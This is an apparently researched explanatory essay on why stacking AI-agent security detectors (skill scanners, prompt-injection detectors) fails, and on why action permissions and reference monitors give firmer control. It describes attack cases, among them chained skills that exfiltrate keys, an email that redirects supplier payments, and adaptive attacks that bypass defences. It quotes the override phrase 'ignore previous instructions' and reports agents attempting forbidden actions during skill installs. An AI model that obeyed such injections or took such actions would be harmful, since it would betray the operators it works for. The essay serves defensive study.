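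Knight and Leveson's test rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level, as the engineer Ganssle relates on his blog. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their programs would probably do little to reduce shared failures. The question is topical again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

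The experiment concerned programs, not detectors, so its numbers don't carry over, but the same assumption appears in work on detectors. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) proposes a detector that takes a vote across the layers of a language model. The paper derives a false-alarm rate that falls exponentially with the number of layers, assuming the layers' decisions are independent. But each layer works on the output of earlier layers, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the derived rate too optimistic.

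Several detectors can also miss the same attack because they all examine the same input. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backup skill that copies login keys into a shared folder and a debugging skill, by another author, that uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. Each skill has a legitimate purpose, but an attacker who can get the agent to run one after the other can publish the keys without altering either skill. Scanners that examine one skill at a time can't find this combination, however many the operator runs.

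The supplier's email poses the same difficulty: a fifth detector that works from the wording alone is no better placed than the first.

### What three scanners added in the human audit

Xiong and Zhang do not report error rates for the three ClawHub scanners as a group, so the rates below are calculated from their published figures.

Of the 276 skills in the pool, about 107 needed review. No scanner flagged 154 of the skills, and about 37 of those (24.16%) needed review. Flagging a skill whenever any scanner flags it therefore catches about 70 of the 107, a sensitivity of 65%. This rule flags 122 skills in total, including about 52 of the 169 harmless ones, so its specificity is 69%. Compared with using the LLM scanner alone, adding the other two scanners raises sensitivity by about 4 percentage points and lowers specificity by about 12.

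If the scanners' misses had been independent, the sensitivity of the three together would have been

1 − (0.389 × 0.783 × 0.749) ≈ 77%

where the numbers in brackets are the three miss rates. Independence would have left about 24 bad skills undetected, but the actual figure is about 37.

Three clean verdicts are therefore about as informative as one from the LLM scanner. A clean verdict multiplies the odds that a skill needs review by a likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. This ratio is 0.35 / 0.69, or about 0.50, for three clean verdicts, and 0.39 / 0.81, or about 0.48, for a clean verdict from the LLM scanner, whatever the other two found. In both cases, the skill still has a 23% to 24% chance of needing review.

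Static analysis and VirusTotal added mostly false alarms to what the LLM scanner found. They flagged about 25 skills that the LLM scanner had passed, and only four or five of those (about 18%) needed review. That is a lower share than the 24% among skills that no scanner flagged.

The annotators labelled only 100 of the 154 unflagged skills, and sampling error alone could put the number needing review between about 29 and 45. The sensitivity of the any-flag rule would then be between about 61% and 71%, still 10 to 13 points below what independence predicts, so the shortfall is probably real. The finding about the 25 extra flags is weaker, since a few different labels could reverse it.

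### Any flag, every flag or a majority

Operators can instead act only when every detector flags an item, or when most of them do. An any-flag rule is at least as sensitive as its most sensitive detector, but no more specific than its least specific one. For an every-flag rule, these limits on sensitivity and specificity are swapped. A majority rule usually falls in between.

Xiong and Zhang's rates only set limits on the results of these rules. The three scanners made about 115 correct flags on 70 different skills, so about 45 flags were repeats. More than one scanner therefore caught between about 23 and 45 of the skills. The number is lowest if all three scanners caught each of those skills, and highest if only two did. The same reasoning applies to the false alarms.

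| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner alone | 61% | 81% |
| Any of the three | 65% | 69% |
| At least two of the three | 21–43% | 92–96% |
| All three | 0–21% | 96–100% |

A majority vote would therefore miss more than half of the skills that needed review. It would also miss at least 83% of the 206 skills that the registry labels malicious. At least one scanner flagged 156 of those 206, but the three scanners raised only 190 flags on them in total, so two or more scanners can have flagged at most 34. The any-flag rule catches all 156, but it flags more than half the registry. VirusTotal alone catches 150 while flagging 7.7% of the registry.

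Detectors that read text can also miss the same attacks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, ran five detectors on 991 hostile passages and 2,707 harmless ones of the kinds that agents meet on the web. The best single detector caught 27.7% of the attacks. The any-flag rule, which flags a passage if any detector does, caught 30.8%. It would have caught about 46% if the detectors' misses had been independent, but they missed largely the same attacks. The rule's false-positive rate was 1.7%, almost exactly the sum of the five individual rates, because the detectors raised false alarms on different passages.

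The majority vote in that test caught only 5.9% of attacks, with no false alarms. Two of the five detectors caught nothing, so a majority required the other three to agree. In one group of 114 passages, one detector caught 96% and another caught 86%, but the majority vote caught none. A majority vote can fail this way whenever some of the detectors are unsuited to the material.

Most of the shared misses were passages that contained no explicit instruction or buried one in other text. All five detectors missed all 186 web-form texts designed to collect personal data without an explicit instruction. Combining detectors was more useful for screenshots. The any-flag rule caught 49.8% of attacks, compared with 38.1% for the best single detector, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 13.8%.

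The any-flag rule becomes stricter still when an operator applies it to groups of items, because larger groups have more chances to trigger a flag. Holzbauer and colleagues counted a Skills.sh skill as malicious if any of the registry's scanners flagged it, and a repository (a project folder on GitHub that can hold many skills) as malicious if any of its skills was. By this standard, 19% of skills and 46% of repositories were malicious, as were 61% of repositories with widely installed skills.

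Agreement between detectors doesn't prove that an item is malicious, either. Holzbauer and colleagues examined 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and their own analyser had flagged as high risk. When they compared each skill with the rest of its repository, only 15 cases still looked suspicious. That count probably understates the danger, because it includes only repositories that looked suspicious and could miss a malicious skill in an otherwise ordinary project. But two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged them all benign. Two scanners that react to the same alarming feature, such as access to passwords, will both flag many legitimate skills that need it.

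Some systems apply an every-flag rule implicitly. SkillSieve, a scanner that Gandhi and colleagues tested against their own, starts with a lightweight check and passes only the riskier skills to language models, so later stages can't catch a harmful skill that the first one dismissed. On a set of 556 labelled cases, SkillSieve flagged 0.6% of harmless skills but caught only 55% of harmful ones.

The better rule depends on what happens after a flag. An every-flag rule suits a severe response, such as deleting a skill from the registry automatically, because a false alarm there harms an innocent author. An any-flag rule suits a minor response that is easy to reverse. Knight and Leveson describe a railway signalling system in the Gothenburg area that ran two programs and turned the lights red whenever their results differed. This delays some trains but guards against a fault in either program,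 unless both make the same mistake. The firm with the office assistant could hold any payment on which its detectors disagree, but this wouldn't stop the supplier's email if every detector passed it.

### Learning how much weight to give each detector

A simple vote counts a good detector and a poor one equally. A weighted vote gives each detector a weight, adds up the weights of those that flag an item, and triggers action if the total exceeds a threshold. Koc and colleagues think learning such a combination from data is promising because the scanners disagree in a regular way. They suggest treating each scanner as an unreliable labeller and building a statistical model that combines the labels into a more reliable one.

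A learned model could also use information that a yes-or-no flag discards, such as the detector's score and the type of warning. SkillSpector's average score is 22 for skills with a clean verdict and 59 for suspicious ones. Its warnings about dangerous code execution appear on 1,327 suspicious skills and 302 clean ones, while its warnings about data exfiltration appear on 996 suspicious skills and 1,196 clean ones. A skill that summarises emails and sends the result to a channel the user chose can trigger a data exfiltration warning while working as described.

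So far, the evidence for weighting detectors' votes alone is weak. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of combining prompt-injection detectors on 255 attacks and 195 harmless texts. Its system, SCOUT, predicts which detectors will be reliable for each text, takes a weighted vote among those, and consults a large language model, GPT-4o, when the vote is close.

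| Method | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 25.1% | 28.2% |
| Vote with fixed weights | 25.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o on every text | 11.8% | 2.1% |
| Equal weights, GPT-4o when uncertain | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| SCOUT | 6.3% | 7.2% |

Adding fixed weights to the majority vote did not change its results. The large improvement came from consulting GPT-4o on uncertain cases. SCOUT's text-by-text predictions then reduced the number of missed attacks from about 20 to 16, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding two more detectors to SCOUT's pool raised its miss rate from 6.3% to 10.2%, although SCOUT also flagged fewer harmless texts.

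SCOUT also missed fewer attacks than GPT-4o alone on two of three outside test sets. On the third, which tests conflicts between instructions of different rank, SCOUT missed 13.8% of attacks and GPT-4o alone missed 0.8%, though SCOUT raised far fewer false alarms. Zhang and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the system.

Xiong and Zhang object to relying on any combined score. They argue that neither a majority vote nor any single scanner can substitute for ground truth, and that a registry should show each scanner's scope and version instead of merging the results into one badge. The dispute is partly about what the weights should be trained to predict. A model trained on ClawHub's verdicts would learn to imitate an automated reviewer that already reads the scanners' output. A model trained only on how often the scanners agree can't distinguish two accurate scanners from two that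 make the same mistakes, unless it assumes something about how their errors are related.

Human labels would avoid both problems, but they are scarce. Three scanners can produce eight combinations of flags, and some of these have very few cases among Xiong and Zhang's 180 labels. Their objection seems right while labels are this scarce, but it doesn't rule out every use of a combined score. They themselves plan to test whether validated scanner results can sensibly order skills for human review. A mistake there would delay a review, while a wrong badge may lead a user to install a dangerous skill.

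Gandhi and colleagues' scanner checks findings instead of counting votes. It collects every finding from its rules and its language-model review, as an any-flag rule would, and then checks each one against the passage of the skill that prompted it. In their tests, this check reduced the false-positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6%, and the scanner still caught 96% of bad skills. They were testing their own product, mostly on deliberately malicious skills. When they ran it on 1,587 public GitHub skills, three analysts confirmed 53 of its 59 findings, but nobody measured how many problems it had missed. Such a check can only discard findings, so it can't recover an item that every detector passed.

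## Why would a better detector still not be enough?

Suppose someone builds a detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags only 1% of harmless documents, in daily use as well as in tests. Few of the detectors described so far come close. Four arguments suggest that an operator still couldn't rely on it alone: attacks are rare, attackers can try again, the same words can be a legitimate instruction or an attack depending on who wrote them, and a proof from the 1980s shows that no detector can be right about every program. The arguments vary in strength, and none of them makes detectors useless.

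### Rare attacks and false alarms

If one document in 10,000 contains an attack, a million documents contain 100 attacks. The detector catches 95 and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless documents, which gives 9,999 false alarms. Of its 10,094 alarms, 95 are real attacks, a precision of 0.94%, so an employee who checked every alarm would find about one attack per 106 alarms.

In general, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*,

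precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Higher sensitivity barely changes the result. A detector that caught all 100 attacks would have a precision of 0.99%. Halving the false-positive rate would help more, but only raise precision to 1.9%. For half of all alarms to be real, false alarms must be no more numerous than hits. This means that *f*(1 − *b*) = *sb*, and so

*f* = *sb* / (1 − *b*) = 0.95 × 0.0001 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.0095%

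That allows one false alarm in about 10,500 harmless documents.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about software that watches computers for break-ins. He imagined a small site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Even if the software recognised all 20 of those records, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false-positive rate, cutting sensitivity from 100% to 70% lowers the share of alarms that are real only from 66% to 58%.

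Axelsson cares about precision because a person has to respond to the alarms. He knew of no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies seem to indicate that most people have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. Burglars have long exploited this, and Axelsson cites advice from 1948 to tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

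The table shows how the imagined detector would perform at other base rates.

| Share of documents that are bad | Precision | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 10.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 0.095% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 0.0095% |
| 1 in 124,000 | 0.077% | 0.00077% |

Clean verdicts, by contrast, look better than they are. In the original example, only 5 of the 989,906 documents that the detector passes are bad, so 99.9995% of its clean verdicts are correct, but 99.99% would be correct even if it passed every document.

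*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports measurements of detectors that examine records of an agent's run. One detector ranks a random attacked run above a random harmless one about 88% of the time. When its threshold is set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of runs are attacked, its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each attack caught. If one run in 1,000 is attacked, the calculated precision is 0.4%. Precision also depends on the kind of harmless runs. At the 2% attack rate, it is 11.7% if they are all ordinary and 3.9% if they are all "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks.

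A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.0095% might exist, but proving it would take a large test. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* harmless documents, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. An operator would have to test about 31,500 harmless documents without a false alarm. Tests of this size are unusual. *PVDetector* (2026), which proposes a detector for single-purpose agents, sets its thresholds on 100 harmless queries. Even with no false alarms on those 100, the true rate could be nearly 3%. Horizon-Labs, the best detector in Liu's agent tests, flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, so its true rate there could be up to 0.9%. On τ-bench, it flagged 0.7% of harmless outputs.

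### How rare are injections?

The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured the rate on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". After reviewing the matches, largely by hand, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million or one in 124,000. At that rate, shown in the last row of the table, the imagined detector would raise about 1,300 false alarms for each true alarm.

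Dangerous injections are even rarer. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections, including those on pages they found through two other search services. Only 13 were attempts to extract secrets or an agent's hidden instructions, and 157 contained destructive commands. In more than 4,000, site owners and others were trying to protect their content or personal data from automated copying.

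The count is too low because a search for known phrases misses injections that are worded differently. If the search found only one in twelve affected pages, the true rate would be about one in 10,000. A crawl also gives every page equal weight, while an attacker can place an injection where agents are likely to read it.

In April 2026 Google published a similar search of Common Crawl. Gemini and then human reviewers checked the phrase matches. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many of those were in research papers and articles about prompt injection. Google gives no total, so its search can't be used to calculate a base rate. It reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 and that most were crude, and it expects their number and sophistication to grow. Even if the rate were ten times what Khodayari and colleagues found, the imagined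 detector's precision would still be below 1%.

Neither search covers mailboxes, and other places have very different base rates. By ClawHub's own verdicts, 206 of 67,453 skills are malicious, or about 0.3%. At that rate, the imagined detector's precision would be about 23%.

The phrase search also shows that very low false-positive rates are possible. It matched 20,350 of the 1.2 billion addresses, and 10,674 of these were harmless, so it wrongly flagged only about 0.0009% of harmless pages. Nearly half of the matches contained a real injection. The false-positive rate was this low because the search looked only for telltale phrases, and nobody knows how many injections it missed.

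An operator can also avoid the problem by checking a smaller set of items. Suppose the firm receives 10,000 emails, of which 20 announce new bank details and one of those 20 is fraudulent. The base rate is 5% among the 20, compared with 0.01% among all the emails. The detector's precision on the 20 would be 83% if its error rates stayed the same, but they would probably be higher because the 19 honest emails are hard negatives that look much like the fraudulent one. With only 20 emails to check, though, the firm can phone all the suppliers instead of relying on the detector.

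### Trying again

If each attack has an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts does so is

1 − 0.95^*n*

If a detector misses 5% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 51% chance of getting at least one attack through in 14 attempts and a 90% chance in 45. At a miss rate of 1%, reaching about the same chances takes 69 and 230 attempts. For small miss rates, the number of attempts needed for an even chance is about 0.69 divided by the miss rate, so a detector that misses a tenth as many attacks forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts.

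A detector's verdicts on repeated attacks may not be independent. If a fraudster sends the same email 14 times, a detector that always gives the same text the same score will miss all 14 or none. Slight variations on one email probably also tend to pass or fail together. An attacker who keeps repeating a style that the detector recognises may never get through, and the formula then overstates the danger.

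A detector's measured miss rate understates the danger if the attacker learns from failures, since later attempts then have a better chance than the first. Many of the detectors in Liu's study can be downloaded by anyone, so an attacker could practise on a private copy and send the operator only the version that passes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to the defence bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations of most of these defences found rates near zero. The 12 defences used various techniques, so these figures are not miss rates for detectors specifically.

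The calculation also leaves out the operator's response. An attacker who makes 45 attempts will on average trigger about 43 alarms. If the operator blocks the attacker after the *k*th alarm, the attacker succeeds only if an attempt gets through before then, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^*k*. That is 5% if the operator acts on the first alarm and 14% if on the third, however many attempts the attacker had planned. To do this, the operator must recognise that the attempts come from the same attacker and find them among the false alarms. An attacker who uses a new address each time, or sends one email to each of 45 firms, is much harder to stop this way.

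An injection that gets past the detector succeeds only if the agent follows it. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which they asked 13 models to summarise pages with planted instructions. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received plain text, but was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. If a detector missed 5% of injections and the agent followed 8% of those, each attempt would have a 0.4% chance of success, and an attacker would need 173 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. The injections in the trials were mostly crude, though, and one written well enough to get past the detector might also be more likely to work on the agent.

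### The same words from different people

"Send the customer list to the address below" is a legitimate order if the firm's manager types it and an injection if it appears on a web page. Suppose 90 of 100 occurrences come from authorized people and 10 from attackers. A detector whose only input is the sentence must treat all 100 the same, so it either misses all 10 attacks or raises 90 false alarms. More training won't help, because the information that separates the two groups isn't in the text.

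The agent's own model has a related weakness, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares this with databases. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Because a language model lacks this separation, David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

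David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. If the office assistant pays a fraudster, it does so with the firm's authority over the bank account. David C sees detection, like training models to give instructions priority, as an attempt to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He advises limiting what the model can do, and not using one where the remaining risk is intolerable.

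Strictly, his argument applies to the agent's model. A separate detector can have information that the text alone doesn't contain. If it scans only tool outputs, the user didn't write the text it scans, so it could flag every instruction there. But harmless documents are full of instructions, such as payment requests in invoices and commands in software manuals, and the user may have asked the agent to follow them. Even researchers differ on which instructions to count. Google classes a note that tells AI tools to add useful context to their summaries as benign, while Khodayari and colleagues count any text that functions as an instruction to an automated agent.

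Giving a detector the user's request doesn't guarantee better results. Sheltron, one of the detectors that Liu tested, accepts the user's goal, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. When Liu supplied the goal, the share of harmless τ-bench outputs that Sheltron flagged rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of τ-bench attacks it caught fell from 95.2% to 65.4%. Sheltron probably hadn't learned to use the information.

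The wording of the question put to the judge also matters. Liu's two general-purpose judges saw the user's request but caught only 14.9% and 8.3% of the attacks in BIPIA. Some of these attacks only change how the agent answers, for example by encoding the answer. Liu asked the judges about things the user hadn't requested, and a judge can easily treat a change of format as part of the requested task.

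More context can help if it is the right context, as when Wu and colleagues showed a model what each command had done in a disposable copy. For the supplier's email, the right context would have to include whether the supplier has really changed banks.

### What Cohen proved

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that spreads by inserting a copy of itself, possibly modified, into other programs, and showed that no program can correctly identify every virus. Even unlimited time and training data would therefore not make a perfect virus detector possible.

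The proof works by contradiction. Suppose there is a program D that examines any other program, always finishes, and returns "virus" if and only if that program is a virus. Someone can then write a program called CV that starts by running D on CV. If D returns "virus", CV does nothing harmful. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects another file. Either result is wrong, so D can't exist.

Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017) gives a proof that doesn't rely on a program containing its own detector, as CV does. Take any program P, prevent it from altering real files, and add an instruction to infect a file after P has finished. The combined program behaves like a virus only if P eventually finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore tell whether any program finishes, but Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar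 results for other kinds of malicious behaviour, including malware that acts only when a particular trigger occurs. A malicious skill might do this by waiting for a certain date.

These proofs rule out very little in practice. They show that a detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs, but as Evans points out, it could still be right nearly all the time. It could also avoid one kind of error entirely, for instance by flagging every program so that it never misses a virus. Cohen noted that any given virus can be detected by some scheme, although any given scheme can be circumvented by some virus. He suggested accepting both false alarms and misses in order to catch many viruses.

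Cohen's theorem covers the code in a skill. An email is not a program in the usual sense, but the idea behind the theorem still applies. Cohen observed that data and programs are not fundamentally different, because information gets its meaning from whatever interprets it. David C says something similar about language models. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some language models no filter much faster than the model can reliably tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof constructs such a model, so it doesn't show that the models in use today are affected.

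This argument has the least bearing of the four on an operator's daily decisions. The ClawHub scanners missed ordinary skills that two human reviewers could identify, and those mistakes were not mathematically unavoidable. The proofs are mainly useful for rebutting sales claims that a product catches everything. David C also warns about products that promise to "stop" prompt injection.

The proofs also allow a different kind of defence. Evans notes that software can watch a program as it runs and interrupt known malicious behaviour, and he sees no theoretical reason why this couldn't work perfectly. But it is difficult to define malicious behaviour precisely without also preventing useful work. Cohen had argued that exact detection by behaviour is impossible too, since a compiler (a program that translates source code) acts like a virus under his definition when it compiles a new version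 of itself. The two positions are compatible because Cohen was asking whether software can always tell legitimate behaviour from illegitimate, whereas a fixed rule such as "this program may not alter other programs" doesn't require that judgement, though it would stop the compiler as well.

### What a detector is still worth

Even at a precision of 0.94%, a flag from the imagined detector is useful evidence, because it raises the chance that a document is bad from one in 10,000 to about one in 106. Whether that justifies a response depends on how burdensome the response is. If an employee needs two minutes to check an alarm, the 10,094 alarms take about 336 hours, or three and a half hours for each attack found. If one in ten of those attacks would have cost the firm €12,000, preventing each such loss takes about 35 hours of checking, which is well worth it. But this calculation only holds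 if the employee reads the ten-thousandth alarm as carefully as the first, and Axelsson's evidence suggests that she won't.

Base rates matter much less when the response to a flag is automatic and mild. The office assistant could still summarise a flagged email but lose the ability to make payments in that session. False alarms would then cause a short delay on 1% of harmless emails, and only 5 of the 100 attacks would reach an assistant that could still make payments.

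Many attacks are also similar enough for a simple detector to catch. Khodayari and colleagues sorted their 15,387 injections into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of the injections. The most common template, a command to ignore existing instructions and return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. The repetition is partly due to their search method, which used a list of known phrases and so found texts that resemble one another. Still, the texts were live on the web, and an agent gains nothing from reading them. Filtering them out also leaves investigators with fewer incidents to examine.

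Flags are useful to an investigator even when they come too late to prevent anything. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full inputs and outputs and its use of tools. He argues that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. Several flags on messages from one sender deserve more attention than the same number spread across the mailbox. Repeated flags on one sender aren't independent evidence, though, because a harmless newsletter about computer security might trigger the detector every week.

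A detector also makes attacks take more effort. With a 5% miss rate and independent attempts, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average to get one past the detector, whereas one would be enough without it. Google observes that attackers generally weigh costs against benefits, and that they have begun to automate their work with AI agents, which reduces the effort per attempt. Attacks also take less effort if many operators use the same detector, since an attack that passes it once may pass it everywhere. Cohen made a similar point about viruses, and thought it sensible for defenders to use a variety of schemes.

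A detector may not deter a fraudster who writes to thousands of firms from throwaway addresses, because twenty times the cost of an email is still almost nothing. It should matter more to a fraudster who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox, because a flagged message may lead the firm to phone the supplier, who would then discover the break-in.

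## What do permissions settle that a verdict cannot?

A fraudster who keeps rewording an email may eventually get one past a detector. But if the payment tool accepts only account numbers the firm already has on file, none of those emails will get the fraudster paid. Nobody has to judge whether an email is honest, because the tool only checks the account number against that list.

This works only if software that the email can't influence enforces the rule. Writing "never pay new accounts" in the agent's prompt isn't enough, because the model may follow the email instead. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model does the checking and correctly denies 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%.

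### Least privilege and the reference monitor

About fifty years ago, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles behind such rules in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which dealt with shared computers. One of them, least privilege, says that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. The office assistant needs to read the supplier records to pay an invoice, but it doesn't need to change them.

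Default deny, which Saltzer and Schroeder call "fail-safe defaults", means that the system refuses anything no rule permits. They prefer it because mistakes are easier to notice. If an operator forgets to permit a harmless action, someone soon complains that it doesn't work. If the operator lists forbidden actions instead and forgets one, the gap may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. A scanner has the same weakness as a list of forbidden actions, since it passes whatever it doesn't recognise as bad.

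Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed since. If the firm removes a supplier from its approved list at noon, a payment tool that relies on the morning's check will still pay that supplier.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) had already described a mechanism for such checks. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson assumed that one of them might be malicious and able to run any program. The defence therefore had to control what programs could reach. A reference monitor checks each attempt to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each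 thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson sets three requirements for the software and hardware that do this checking. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, it must run on every access, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He found that GCOS III, an operating system of the time, met none of them. It suspended its memory checks during much of the work it did for users, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had repeatedly broken into it. A language model is far harder to analyse than GCOS III, which is a good reason to let the model propose actions but not be the only check on them.

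A reference monitor also depends on knowing who is making the request, and Anderson leaves that to other controls. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that an agent's valid credential may give it access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. The firm's bank login, for example, works for a payment to anyone.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the firm puts a check of this kind between the assistant and its tools. When the assistant proposes a call, the check identifies the class of action, such as reading, paying or changing a record, and then the resource, such as a mailbox or a bank account. It looks for a rule that covers this class of action on this resource. Depending on the rule, the check allows the call, holds it until a person decides, or refuses it and returns an error to the assistant. If no rule matches, the check refuses the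 call.

The rules in this table are invented.

| Proposed call | Class | Resource | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the supplier's email | Read | Shared mailbox | Reading is permitted | Allow |
| Pay €900 to an account on file | Payment | Listed account | Permitted up to €5,000 | Allow |
| Pay €12,000 to an account on file | Payment | Listed account | Above €5,000, the manager decides | Hold |
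| Pay €12,000 to the account in the email | Payment | Unlisted account | No rule permits it | Refuse |
| Replace the supplier's account number | Change | Supplier records | The assistant may not change them | Refuse |

The rule on supplier records protects the payment rule. If the assistant could change the records, it could replace the supplier's account number with the one in the email and then pay that account, which would by then be on file.

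None of these decisions depends on the wording of the email. The check gives the same result every time, whether a detector has labelled the email clean or malicious.

Some tools are much easier to check than others. A payment tool has a field for the account number, so the software can read it directly. A browser agent may act only through clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu and colleagues consider it nonsensical to write rules at that level. They describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to a website, where the software can recognise an action such as posting a comment. A command shell, which programming agents use constantly, is also hard to check because there are many ways to write the same command.

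### Clean skills that instruct forbidden actions

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) measured how often skills on the ClawHub registry have a clean verdict but call for an action that an operator may not permit. Both work for Pheo, which sells a gate for agents' actions, and they tested only Pheo's gate. Of 66,192 skills, 29,257 had a clean verdict from all three scanners and from ClawHub's own automated judge. Taneja and Weber ran the gate over the code blocks in these skills' instructions and found 705 skills that tell the agent to do something many operators forbid. Of these, 658 tell the agent to fetch code from the internet and run it. Most of the rest involve reading stored credentials or running destructive commands.

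One of the 705 skills tells the agent to download a software company's installer and run it immediately. Taneja and Weber agree with the scanners that this skill is clean, because the installer is what the company says it is. A two-person start-up might be happy for an agent to run it, while a bank might forbid agents to run any code that its staff haven't reviewed. A scanner has to give both the same verdict. Taneja and Weber infer that many operators forbid the action, but they didn't survey any. They base the inference on two published security standards, one of which requires organisations to block unauthorised scripts.

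The practice is less widespread than the count of 705 skills suggests, because one publisher, oomol, accounts for 506 of them by repeating the same installation line throughout its catalogue. The other 199 come from 134 publishers. In a hand audit of 100 of the 705, 92 did instruct the action in question, a precision of 92% (95% interval: 85% to 97%). Five of the eight errors were commands that downloaded data and only reformatted it. None of the 92 showed signs of malicious intent, though a single person reading code blocks could easily miss a competent attacker. The gate also ignored instructions written in ordinary prose, so it may have missed many other skills.

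Download-and-run instructions appear in 2.25% of the skills that every detector rated clean and 1.73% of all skills. Choosing only skills with clean verdicts therefore would not reduce how often an operator with a rule about such instructions has to enforce it.

A second experiment compared what skills tell an agent to do with what it does. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the instructions of 39 skills in a sandbox and ran 144 commands, of which only two appeared word for word in the instructions. Another 50 (34.7%) belonged to a class of action found in no code block of the skill's document, so someone who had approved the skill after reading its code blocks would not have anticipated them. In this small sample, however, all 50 were ordinary shell commands, the gate's most general class, and none was in a more severe class than a reader of the document would have expected.

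In the third experiment, the agent had to install each of 53 skills and confirm that it worked. All 53 had clean verdicts and documented an action that the gate never lets an agent take unattended. The agent attempted such an action in 23 of them (43%), and the gate stopped it in all 23. Taneja and Weber counted attempts using the gate's own classification, so the result shows only that the gate reliably stops the actions it recognises as forbidden. If the gate had misclassified a forbidden command as an ordinary one, the command would not have been counted as an attempt or as a failure to stop one.

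The 43% also depends heavily on the set-up. In an earlier run the figure was four of 54. Taneja and Weber think this was mainly because the agent couldn't execute commands and spent its turns testing its tools. They use the new rate to estimate that about 281 of the 705 skills would lead an agent to attempt a forbidden action. That estimate is shaky because the experiment used one skill per publisher, while most of the 705 come from a single publisher.

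### Recognising what a command does

Pheo's gate sorts commands into 33 classes by matching patterns, without a language model. If a command matches several classes, the gate chooses the most severe, and if it matches none, the gate treats it as an ordinary shell command. The gate doesn't read the skill's prose, so a reassuring description has no effect. The check typically adds 68 milliseconds to each tool call.

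Taneja and Weber tested the gate on 59 rewrites of risky commands, each with the same effect as the original. The gate recognised 75% of the rewrites, or 52% when each rewriting technique counted equally. They treat 52% as the main result because the techniques the gate handles well have the most test cases. The gate examines one command at a time, so it misses dangers that arise only from several commands together. Taneja and Weber say they didn't design it to withstand attackers who know its patterns.

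A rule such as "never run downloaded code" can't be false, but software has to recognise downloaded code to enforce it, and the part of the gate that does this is a detector that misses some of it. The detector makes the same mistake every time, which helps auditors but also attackers who have found a gap. The payment tool hardly has this problem, since an account number is either on the list or not. Operators can therefore make rules more reliable by replacing the shell with a few narrow tools where the work allows it.

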